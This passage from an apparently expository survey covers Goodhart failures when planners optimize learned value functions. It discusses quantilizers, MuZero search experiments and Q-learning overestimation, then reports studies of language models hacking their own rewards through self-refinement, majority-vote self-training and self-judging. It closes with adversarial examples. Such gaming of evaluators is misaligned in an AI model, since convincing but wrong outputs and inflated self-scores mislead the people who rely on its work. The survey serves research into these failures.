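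In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the choice out of the range where score and value are correlated. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolating within data and extrapolating beyond them. It considers extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system is scaled up. Rare large errors fit the extremal description. Heavy-tailed error is harder to classify because the error has the same distribution for every plan, as in regressional Goodhart, yet the connection between score and value disappears at high scores.

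The other two kinds are causal and adversarial. A causal failure occurs when the score tracks something that merely accompanies value, such as the length of an answer. In an adversarial failure, an agent deliberately games the measure. The plain tree search described earlier doesn't deliberately game anything, so its failures are better described as extremal, although the plans it finds may be adversarial inputs in the sense used here.

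### Counting plans

Each extra step multiplies the number of possible plans, but this alone does not show that a long-range planner must find terrible plans with very high scores.

Having more overvalued plans doesn't by itself make a random search more likely to find one, because good plans multiply as well and the chance depends on the proportion that are overvalued. Suppose an agent has ten options at each of 20 steps, and a trick works only if the agent picks the right option every time. A planner that draws a trillion plans at random has about one chance in 100 million of finding it. But if the score rises a little with each correct step, a planner that improves one step at a time needs only 200 evaluations. Whether a planner can reach a bad plan depends on whether scores rise along the way to it, which can't be inferred from the number of plans.

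Kwa and colleagues searched for nonsense that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. They estimated that there were more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, and used an attack that follows the network's gradients. The best input it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for a chatbot's ordinary answers. They acknowledge that a better search might have found a much higher score, but having so many possible inputs did not make high-scoring ones easy to find.

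### Theorems about harm

The theorem on heavy tails shows that the search is wasted, but showing that it causes serious harm requires a further assumption about what the score leaves out.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth studies objectives that omit some of what people care about. In his example, happiness *x* and beauty *y* both matter, the true value is *x* + *y*, and limited resources impose the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An agent that maximizes happiness alone puts all the resources into it and ends at about *x* = 4.25, *y* = 0, for a true value of about 4.25. That is worse than where the world began if it started at (3, 3), with a value of 6, but slightly better if it started at (2, 2), with a value of 4.

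Neth's condition for ending up worse off, which he calls Actual Balance, is that some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible world where it is at its minimum is worse than today's. This makes precise Stuart Russell's point about unconstrained variables, which the idea of edge instantiation draws on. The result applies only to the long run and doesn't estimate how much optimization it takes to end up worse off. It also fits a hand-written goal better than a learned one, since a network trained on many examples may respond to every feature that matters but give some of them the wrong weight.

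A stronger theorem covers learned objectives too. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximizes a fixed score for outcomes. The paper compares this agent with two baselines. The first is the best a policy can do with no information about the world or its designers' wishes, like a robot that falls over because its network is untrained. The second is a fully informed agent that maximizes an arbitrary objective and may rearrange the world to do so. An outcome is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. The paper gives conditions under which the agent ends in catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives good results, much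 as the 100,000-plan budget did above.

Much of the harm comes from the setting. Marklund and colleagues consider worlds where nearly all outcomes are worth far less than the present one, and their agent can bring about any outcome its environment allows. Someone who doubts that a real planner comes close to perfect maximization can accept the theorem without expecting the catastrophe.

### Quantilizers and soft optimization

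If hard maximization is the problem, an agent could maximize less. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which starts from a trusted distribution over plans, such as the plans a human miner might make. A *q*-quantilizer ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, weighting each plan by its probability in the trusted distribution.

This makes no plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. So for any cost that is never negative, including one the designers failed to think of,

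expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the trusted distribution

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gave two examples in its announcement *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015). Setting *q* to 0.1 multiplies the expected cost by at most 10, and setting it to 0.01 multiplies it by at most 100. If one human plan in a million is disastrous, a 0.01-quantilizer picks a disastrous one at most once in 10,000 choices, however highly the value function rates it. A maximizer choosing among 10 million such plans would almost certainly pick a disastrous one if those plans scored highest.

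The 1/*q* cap is stricter than the penalty developers often use when training chatbots. That penalty discourages the model from straying from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, an average of how much the probabilities have changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Such a policy makes an extremely rare, high-scoring action more likely, though still very rare. This can mean multiplying the action's probability by billions, which a quantilizer cannot do.

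This kind of safety reduces performance. In the normal model with *s* = 1, a 0.1-quantilizer gets an average intended value of 1.24, a 0.01-quantilizer gets 1.88 and a 0.001-quantilizer gets 2.38. The best of a million plans would get about 3.4 if there were no freak errors. Moving from the 0.1-quantilizer to the 0.001-quantilizer roughly doubles the benefit but makes the bound on hidden harm 100 times looser.

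The guarantee also depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If one in 100 plans from that distribution is disastrous, a 0.01-quantilizer may choose nothing else. Repeated choices weaken the guarantee too. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of 20 steps with *q* = 0.1 can make a whole sequence 10²⁰ times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also needs a limit on how much better than its score a plan can be. Without that limit, the trusted plans might look safe on average only because a few with large benefits the score misses offset many with harms it misses, and the quantilizer could drop the beneficial plans and keep the harmful ones. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned its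 score by leaning forward, and the agent trained to maximize that score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizing agents on all three tasks. However, they clearly outperformed plain imitation of human play only on the hopping task, at *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) proposes a way to choose *q*. Designers can measure how well the learned values predict true values on ordinary plans that the system did not train on. This gives an upper limit on the average error, and selecting harder raises this limit by at most a factor of 1/*q*. The agent then picks the distribution over plans that does best under the least favourable true values consistent with the limit. A more accurate value function therefore allows a harder search. In some of Gillen's toy examples,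 the agent avoids the highest-scoring plans because their scores are too uncertain.

The "bigger target" of the title is the range of learned values that would be good enough. Gillen argues that a softly optimizing agent could work from a rough goal for a single task, such as running an experiment, without a correct account of everything people care about. He admits that developers would be tempted to increase the optimization for better results, and that such an agent might build a successor that maximizes. Gillen has since said that most of his writing from before mid-2023 doesn't represent his current views on how difficult alignment is. The bound doesn't depend on those views, but it does require some ordinary plans to be good enough for the job, which is a serious restriction if no human knows how to do it.

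### Errors in a trained network

Most of these calculations treat candidate plans as independent draws, each with its own error. A planner's candidates are often similar, and a network that overrates one room full of cut glass will probably overrate the next. A thousand such plans therefore give the agent far fewer than a thousand independent chances to go wrong. But once a search has found one overrated room, it can easily find others with higher scores. The number of plans considered is thus a poor measure of how strongly a real planner optimizes against its value function.

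Heavy tails are also hard to identify in a network. A network that accepts inputs of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs and therefore a highest possible score, so its errors cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count errors as effectively heavy-tailed if they get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well over their range. They examined the scores that two reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts and found that most of the distributions looked roughly normal, with one ambiguous case. Samples of that size would probably miss errors that occur once in a million texts. The theorems also concern the error rather than the score, and nobody can compute the error without knowing the intended value.

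If the tails are light and the errors are independent of true quality, heavy optimization should not lower that quality. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already observed such a fall with other reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, and that whatever earns an answer an undeserved high score also tends to make it worse, though they don't know why.

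## Experiments on systems that search against their own learned evaluations

The rules of a game define the intended values, so researchers can let a trained agent search more and see whether it plays better or worse.

### MuZero with a larger search budget

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this experiment on MuZero, the game-playing program that plans with a learned world model and value function. The study is old for the field, but few later studies test the argument as directly.

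They trained MuZero on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, the toy maze game Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three tasks that involved balancing or moving a simulated body. During training, MuZero used 10 simulations per move in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 in the rest.

In tests on every task except Go, raising the budget after training to as many as 625 simulations left the median score 4.7 percentage points below the score at the normal budget. Scores rose slightly on Sokoban and Acrobot (a double pendulum that the agent must swing upright), fell on Minipacman, and showed no overall change on the other tasks.

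Some of that loss could come from the world model, since small prediction errors add up over a long imagined future. To separate the two sources of error, Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the game's simulator, which predicts perfectly. More search then tended to help on every task but Hero, though the median gain was only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled, but the simulator also exposed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

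More search lowered reward most clearly in unfamiliar mazes. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned world model, reward rose very slightly as search increased, then began to fall at 125 simulations. With the exact simulator, reward didn't begin to fall until 3,125 simulations, about 300 times the number used in training. The learned model can't explain this later fall because the simulator had replaced it, so the remaining possible causes are the value function and the policy network that suggests moves.

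Another experiment replaced MuZero's usual tree search with breadth-first search. The usual search uses the policy network to choose which moves to explore, so it spends most of its simulations on moves the agent was already likely to make. Breadth-first search ignores the policy network and tries every action before looking further ahead. Sokoban has five possible actions, so after five simulations the agent has a value for each and takes the action with the highest value. This agent did far worse than one that followed the policy network without searching. Performance also collapsed when the search used the exact simulator, which left the value function as the only learned part the search relied on.

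Hamrick and colleagues think the cause is that value errors are larger for actions the policy rarely takes. MuZero learned its values from games in which it mostly took the actions its policy favoured, so it had little experience of where other actions lead. Breadth-first search evaluates those actions too and picks whichever scores highest. Their version also passed the highest value back up the tree, whereas the usual search passes back an average. Using the highest value favours overestimates by itself. They inferred the value errors from the drop in playing performance and did not measure them for individual actions.

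This illustrates the alignment argument on a small scale, because the evaluator was the agent's own, no outside feedback corrected it during the test, and a wider search led to worse choices. But the agents just played badly, and nothing in the results suggests that they were skilfully pursuing some other goal.

### Why Go programs gain from search

Search at test time helped a great deal on 9×9 Go, and Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that MuZero plays Go better with more simulations. Any explanation of why search fails also has to account for these results.

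A likely reason is that MuZero also searches while it trains. If the search picks an overrated move, the program plays it, loses, and learns a lower value for positions like the one it led to. The value function is therefore trained on the kinds of position that its own search tends to choose.

Hamrick and colleagues measured how much search in training matters by turning parts of it off. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100, a version that looked only one step ahead had a median score of 46.7. Using deep search only to work out what the policy should learn raised this to 68.5, and using it only to choose moves during training gave 66.7. Using it for both gave 90.3, even without search at test time. So most of the benefit came from search during training, where real outcomes could correct it. But training with too many simulations lowered performance on many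 tasks.

Each game of Go also ends with an exact result. The diamond agent's trainers could provide something similar only if they could always tell diamonds from glass.

### Overestimation in Q-learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers knew about a related problem long before MuZero. Q-learning is a standard method that trains a value function partly on its own estimates. Write Q(*s*, *a*) for the estimated value of taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, the agent moves this estimate towards

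*r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*)

where *r* is the reward it received, *s′* is the state it reached, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available there. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz pointed out in 1993 that this maximum is biased upwards if the estimates are noisy. It is the optimizer's curse again, but here the inflated number becomes the next training target.

Suppose ten actions are equally good in every state and each estimate has a random error between −1 and 1. The largest of ten such errors averages 0.82. If the values are already too high by *b* on average, the next round of targets raises this overestimate to γ(*b* + 0.82), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, *b* settles at about 7.4, nine times the overestimate from a single choice. The overestimate is usually smaller in real tasks, because some actions are clearly better than others and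 episodes end.

Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) reduces overestimation bias by picking the action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another. An action overestimated by chance in the first set will usually not be overestimated as much in the second.

An agent that acts in the world also gets some correction from the results. If it overrates an action, it tends to try that action, and the disappointing reward brings the estimate down. An agent that learns from a fixed record of past behaviour never tries the overrated action, so the estimate stays high, and taking the maximum over actions spreads the error to the states that lead there. The errors tend to be largest for actions missing from the record. If the diamond agent learned only from logs of miners at work, it would have no evidence that a room of cut glass is worthless.

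In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) found that search can cause a similar problem even while an agent is still collecting data. They compared two agents for controlling simulated bodies, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q, which have similar architectures and similarly accurate learned world models. Adding the same search procedure improved TD-MPC2 on nearly every task but made MR.Q consistently worse.

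They attribute the overestimates to a mismatch between search, which chooses the agent's actions, and the value function's training targets, which assume that the policy network will choose what comes next. The search therefore uses value estimates for actions on which the value function has had little training, and some of those estimates are too high. Feedback from the environment was available throughout but did not remove the overestimates. Here too, they led to poor performance at the intended task.

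Two other studies of the same family of planners fit this account. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) measured persistent overestimation in TD-MPC2 and found it worse when the body had many joints to control. TD-MPC2 still did very well on some tasks. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found that episodes with lower returns had larger value errors, whichever planner the agent used. This is only a correlation, and a hard situation could cause both the low returns and the errors.

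Search can also fail for reasons other than value errors. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which one action out of ten leads forward and the rest make reward impossible. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63 per cent chance of finding a good one if it looks three steps ahead, but only about one chance in 10 million if it looks ten steps ahead. At ten steps it will almost certainly fail, even if its model and values are perfect. A drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that search is exploiting value errors, unless the researchers also check the values.

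### Conservative values and their price

Chang and colleagues address this problem by training several value functions and using the lowest of their estimates. They built this method into a new agent, MRS.Q, and tested it on more than 50 tasks with the same settings throughout. It consistently outperformed earlier agents, both with and without search.

Taking the minimum of several value functions works because their estimates tend to differ most for unfamiliar actions. If ten value functions have independent normal errors with standard deviation *s*, the lowest estimate is on average 1.54*s* below the true value. This lowers the score of a familiar mining plan with *s* = 0.1 by about 0.15, and that of an unfamiliar plan with *s* = 3 by about 4.6. Conservative Q-learning, another method for learning from fixed data, has a similar effect because it trains the value function to give low scores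 to actions absent from the data.

This caution makes the agent reject some good ideas. If a new kind of press is truly worth 9 and has *s* = 3, its conservative score averages about 4.4, and the agent will usually prefer a familiar seam worth 5, which scores about 4.85. The agent stays close to what it already knows, which is a poor result if the designers wanted it to discover something.

The method also assumes that the value functions make different mistakes. Ten networks that all learned to value "shiny objects" from the same training will all overrate the glass, so even the lowest of their scores will be far too high. Taking the lowest score removes random errors much more easily than shared ones, and the alignment argument is mostly about shared errors.

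### False peaks on the way to a goal

Sometimes more planning repairs a faulty value function. In *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, Bagatella and Martius (2023) studied agents that explored an environment with no task, then had to reach assigned goals without further practice. Each agent had 200,000 steps of experience, or about two hours in real time. Its value function V(*s*; *g*) estimated how promising state *s* was for reaching goal *g*.

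They looked for a particular kind of artifact in the learned values, a false peak. A state *s*\* is a false peak if

highest value anywhere > V(*s*\*) > highest value among the other states reachable in one step

A perfect value function for reaching goals has no false peaks, because the next state on the best route always has a higher value. The learned value functions had false peaks, and in a simulated maze, an agent that always moved to the neighbouring state with the highest learned value got stuck in a corner.

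An agent can escape a false peak by looking further ahead. Assuming an accurate world model and a thorough search, a planner that looks at most *k* steps ahead will stay at a false peak that is higher than everything within *k* steps, while one that looks far enough ahead will find a better state and head for it. In the experiments, planning usually beat the policy network. Runs that avoided false peaks also tended to succeed more often, except where the task needed little foresight.

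Some peaks in the learned values were too wide for the planner to escape within its 15-step horizon. Instead of relying on long-range values, Bagatella and Martius multiplied short-range ones along a chain of states the agent had actually visited. Success rates rose significantly in the two tasks that needed long routes, the maze and a room where the agent had to press buttons in order.

This is good evidence against the claim that more planning always makes value errors worse. However, it doesn't carry over to the diamond agent, because of the first inequality. A longer search leads away from a false peak because there are higher values elsewhere, but it leads the diamond agent towards the glass room, which has the highest value of all the agent's options.

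Bagatella and Martius found that conservative methods, which included extra corrections for fixed data, did not consistently outperform TD3, a standard algorithm that already uses the lower of two value estimates. They suspect this is because a curious agent visits most of the environment, so few actions are unfamiliar. The agents judged states by their own learned values and got no outside correction after exploring. An agent that gets stuck in a corner is incompetent, even if its learned values are highest there.

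### Planners that survive bad values

In *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, Zawalski, Góral and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the learned value functions of programs that solve puzzles such as Rubik's Cube. Without noise, an ordinary best-first search, which always explores the most promising state next, solved nearly every puzzle. As the noise grew, its success rate fell, in some cases to zero.

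Programs that planned in steps of several moves held up much better, and the success rate of one hardly changed. *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks* (Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues, 2021) had suggested an explanation. Neighbouring states have such similar values that noise can easily reverse their order, but a state several moves closer to the solution usually still gets a higher value. These programs also use the value function less often, because a separate network proposes the steps.

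These solvers use learned values to decide where to search, but accept a solution only when an exact test confirms that the puzzle is solved. A bad value function can waste the whole search budget, but it can't make the program accept a scrambled cube as solved. The diamond agent has no equivalent test, because it also uses its learned score to decide which plan is good enough to carry out.

*DynamAuction* (2026) found that an agent could tolerate some noise in its learned value estimates even without an exact test. The agent bids in simulated repeated auctions and uses the estimates to plan. Its average reward was about 4.28 with 80 imagined futures per decision and 3.88 with 10. Multiplying the value estimates by moderate random noise lowered the average reward by about 0.17, and doubling the noise lowered it by 0.35. But removing one systematic effect, called fatigue, from the estimates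 lowered it by 0.48, close to the reward of a simpler bidding rule.

More search therefore helped over this range, although the learned values were imperfect. The damage from leaving out fatigue also suggests that the size of an error matters less than whether it is always in the same direction. Again, the agent's mistakes only reduced its reward, and none of its behavior amounted to pursuing a rival goal.

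### Language models that revise their own work

A language model can act as both planner and evaluator by drafting, criticizing and revising text. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 23 college application essays. One instance of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rated an essay from 1 to 10 against a human-written rubric and suggested improvements. A second instance of the same model rewrote the essay, and the two repeated this five times.

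The researchers then hired people with a background in the humanities to rate the essays using the same rubric. Three people read each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay. At the start, the model and the people gave similar ratings. As the revisions went on, the model's ratings rose well above the human ones, which dropped in the last round. The ratings diverged on depth, detail and style, but both sets kept rising for grammar and punctuation.

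Pan and colleagues found that a third instance, which was given each essay without the earlier conversation, gave ratings close to the human ones, so a model's preference for its own prose probably doesn't explain the gap between the judge's ratings and the human ones. That gap was statistically significant only when the author and the judge had been given the same number of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both instances to misread the rubric in the same way.

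The system evaluated its own essays, and the human ratings came too late to correct its evaluations. The model kept writing fluent essays that fit its own interpretation of the rubric, a mild case of competently pursuing the wrong goal. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and human ratings were rising again by the last rounds. Both models are long out of date, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current systems.

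Later work on AI research agents is more encouraging, with some gaps. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) used one family of models both to generate research ideas and to judge them. When outside models judged 72 ideas without being told how each had been produced, they still favoured the refined ones. No human experts took part.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), agents reviewed their own ideas, experiments and papers and revised any that scored too low. For two of the agents, Claude Code and Kimi Code, revision raised the scores of ideas and experiments by 2 to 3 points on average, but revising a paper tended to leave its score unchanged or lower it. Pan and colleagues saw self-assigned scores rise when the essays were not improving, so these gains need an outside check. The agents did not seem to favour themselves when they reviewed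 one another's papers. Kimi Code, for instance, scored all the papers generously and did not give its own the highest marks.

### Training on a model's own majority answers

Training a model to get higher marks from itself is a stronger form of optimization than revising a draft, because it changes the model. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did this without a separate judge. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times, took the most common answer as correct, and rewarded every attempt that matched it.

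Training the model on rewards it gave itself at first roughly doubled its accuracy on held-out competition problems, and on two of three training sets it matched the best results of training with the true answers. On the third and hardest set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The reward the model gave itself jumped at the same time. By the end, the model was writing what looked like random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question.

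A model can earn the maximum under this reward by giving the same answer every time, because every attempt then agrees with the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer to a question pushes the model towards always giving the answer it already gives most often, which also explains the early gains. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 45 per cent of the time and gives various wrong answers otherwise. On another, it is right 30 per cent of the time but gives the same wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. Training makes it always right on the first and always wrong on the second, which raises its average accuracy from 37.5 to 50 per cent.

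That proof covers one question at a time. The collapse on DAPO also involved a habit that spread from question to question, and the theory in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) does not cover that spread either.

Shafayat and colleagues prevented or delayed the collapse in several ways. They needed known answers to only 1 per cent of the problems to decide when to stop training. Taking the majority answers from a fixed copy of the original model kept training stable, and the results were about as good. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse. When they trained on a test set of just 30 problems, the model settled on one answer to each and stayed accurate.

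He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, extended this to many ways of rewarding a model for agreement or confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. When it fell depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched the truth, and much less on engineering choices. Small training sets avoided collapse even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong. In tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one, rewards based on checking gave steady improvement, though He and colleagues call that evidence preliminary. Developers have also built safeguards meant to intervene before a wrong majority takes over. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that these safeguards help but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

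It is hard to say whether a collapsed model is incompetent or is competently pursuing agreement. A model that produces random text looks incompetent, but *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models before and after a majority-vote collapse and found similar performance on coding and general-knowledge tests. The collapsed models' written reasoning stayed largely orderly but ended with a wrong but consistent answer. This behavior is closer to competent pursuit of the wrong thing. It isn't goal misgeneralization as usually defined, because the training signal itself rewarded agreement instead of truth.

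### A model that asks itself whether it is right

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had a model judge its own answers directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. After each solution, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and rewarded it according to the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent, close to the results of training with the true answers.

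Training then continued long after accuracy had levelled off. The model's reward for getting a "Yes" from itself kept rising, but its accuracy at arithmetic fell sharply. Its solutions became formulaic, giving empty assurances that the answer had to be right or repeating the final answer over and over.

Adding three other models as judges and averaging the verdicts did not prevent the collapse, because the trained model found patterns that most of the judges accepted. A little outside feedback was much more effective. Accuracy declined only slightly when the judge had the true answers to 1 per cent of the problems, and it stayed stable with 10 per cent.

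*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far of what happens to the errors. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. The model had to answer without working through the problem first, which kept its accuracy low. Zhou checked the results against an answer key that neither the model nor the training used.

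The share of answers that the model accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. Its wrong answers had become more convincing, and other models accepted them too. The table gives the share of wrong answers that various judges accepted, in the most conservative of three runs.

| Judge | Before self-training | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
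| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma all agree | 44% | 55% |

Zhou's inflated scores differ from the inflated progress reports in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, where fixed rules scored the systems and a fresh set of test questions would reveal their true level. Zhou's scores stayed inflated when new judges marked the work, because the judges all tended to overrate answers that look plausible.

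The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the model's error rate, because the share of accepted answers can't exceed 100 per cent. At 21 per cent accuracy the gap could have reached 79 points, and it reached about 74. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, it started at 84 per cent accuracy and the gap was only about 9 points. Acceptance didn't always rise at low accuracy. With Google's Gemma-3-12B in place of Qwen, it rose in three runs out of five and stayed flat in the other two.

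Zhou also tried search without any training, which is closer to what a planner does. A smaller model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and Zhou selected the ones the model judged correct. With a single program per problem, the model accepted about 47 per cent, and 27 per cent passed the real tests. With the best of 16, it accepted about 88 per cent, and 29 per cent passed. The extra search made the model far more confident in its choices but barely improved them.

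In the arithmetic experiment, training made the model better at producing answers that passed its own inspection. It did not make the model worse at arithmetic or give it a new goal in any rich sense. Replacing the model's verdict with the answer key removed the inflation and raised accuracy by about 3 points, so the harm came from the self-judgment rather than the training method.

To address this, Zhou made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer. When told to recompute the answer and reject the candidate if in doubt, the judge still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers, but committing to an answer first cut this to 1.2 per cent. The judge could already solve these problems, but seeing a plausible answer had biased its verdicts. In training with a stricter version, where the judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate, it accepted none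 of about 380 wrong answers, even though the training was optimizing against this check. Accuracy, however, stayed flat.

The remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem. On the coding task, it made the smallest judge slightly worse because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. The remedy also requires a final answer that a program can compare exactly, so it suits arithmetic problems but not a plan for running a mine.

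## What scores highest on a learned concept

The effect of a search on a learned concept is easy to see with image classifiers. A classifier scores a picture on each of its categories, such as "bird" or "face", and anyone can check whether the picture that scores highest on "bird" shows a bird. The diamond agent depends on the same kind of concept, and Turner worried that the objects that activate it most may not be diamonds.

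### How a search fools a classifier

To make an adversarial example, an attacker typically starts with a photograph *x* and looks for a small change δ that raises the score *s* of some wrong category:

maximize *s*(*x* + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the overall size of the change, and ε is a limit small enough that the picture looks the same to a person. The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the score, and shrinks the total change to the limit whenever it goes over.

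Random noise of the same size hardly ever works. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of them, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and each number may change by 0.01. Changes in random directions mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.04. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by about 15. Real networks are more complicated than weighted sums, but the example shows how a model can pass many random tests and still fail when an optimizer searches for changes that raise the score.

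### Patterns that people don't see

On one account, adversarial examples exist because classifiers have learned something true about the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. If the two categories have labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, then a feature is

- useful if E[*y f*(*x*)] > 0, so that it tends to agree with the label;
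- robustly useful if E[min<sub>δ</sub> *y f*(*x* + δ)] > 0, so that it still tends to agree after an attacker makes the worst change allowed.

A dog's ears are a robust feature, because a faint change to the pixels can't remove them. A faint texture might identify dogs just as well in ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse it. Training rewards only accuracy, so the network uses both features.

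To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, and altered each one slightly until a classifier put it in a chosen wrong category. They then labelled it with that category, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

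The new network classified 63.3 per cent of images correctly when the researchers had chosen the wrong categories at random. In a harder version, they used a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat, so that the visible features always pointed to the wrong answer, and the network still got 43.7 per cent right. Guessing would get 10 per cent, and normal training gets 95.3 per cent. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats. This helps explain why an image that fools one network often fools another, since both have probably learned the same patterns.

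It is less clear how many adversarial examples work this way. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes. They cite examples, built by Preetum Nakkiran, that can't be used to train a new network to classify well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one trained network. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many of the hidden patterns may be small parts of things people do recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are as useful as they look, and proposes the harder test of whether a network can learn good general representations from them alone.

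What scores highest matters to the diamond agent's designers because taking the lowest of several learned scores removes only errors that the value functions don't share. If diamonds always had a certain glint during training, all of the functions will have learned to score that glint highly.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) looked for an explanation in geometry instead. Their task was to tell whether a point with 500 coordinates lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, so every input had a known right answer.

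One of their networks is simple enough to write down exactly. After a rotation of the coordinates, it computes

α₁*z*₁² + α₂*z*₂² + … + α₅₀₀*z*₅₀₀² − 1

and answers "outer sphere" if the result is positive. It is right about every point on both spheres only if all 500 αs lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. In the network that trained on a million points and then passed every random test, at least 325 αs were outside that range.

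The mistakes cancel out at random points. On the inner sphere, the squares of the coordinates add up to 1, and at a random point each coordinate contributes only a little, so the weighted sum is close to the average α. If that average is about 0.8, the network answers correctly. But suppose one α is 1.2. Where that axis meets the inner sphere, the weighted sum is 1.2, and the network places the point on the outer sphere. A random sample would almost never land near that point, but a search can move towards it step by step.

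Gilmer and colleagues also trained a more conventional network on 50 million points, and again saw no errors in 10 million samples from each sphere. They then searched for errors along the surface of the sphere, so every point they tried was a legitimate input. On the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

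Gilmer and colleagues prove that errors on the inner sphere must be close to typical points unless they are extraordinarily rare. If a model gets a fraction μ of the sphere wrong in *n* dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√*n*

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions this gives 0.10 for an error rate of 1 per cent and 0.23 for a rate of one in 10 million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance.

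Photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Gilmer and colleagues found support for this in a test on handwritten digits. They constructed a set of errors that covers 1 per cent of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors only 1.3 away, so geometry doesn't rule out a much more robust network than the one training produced.

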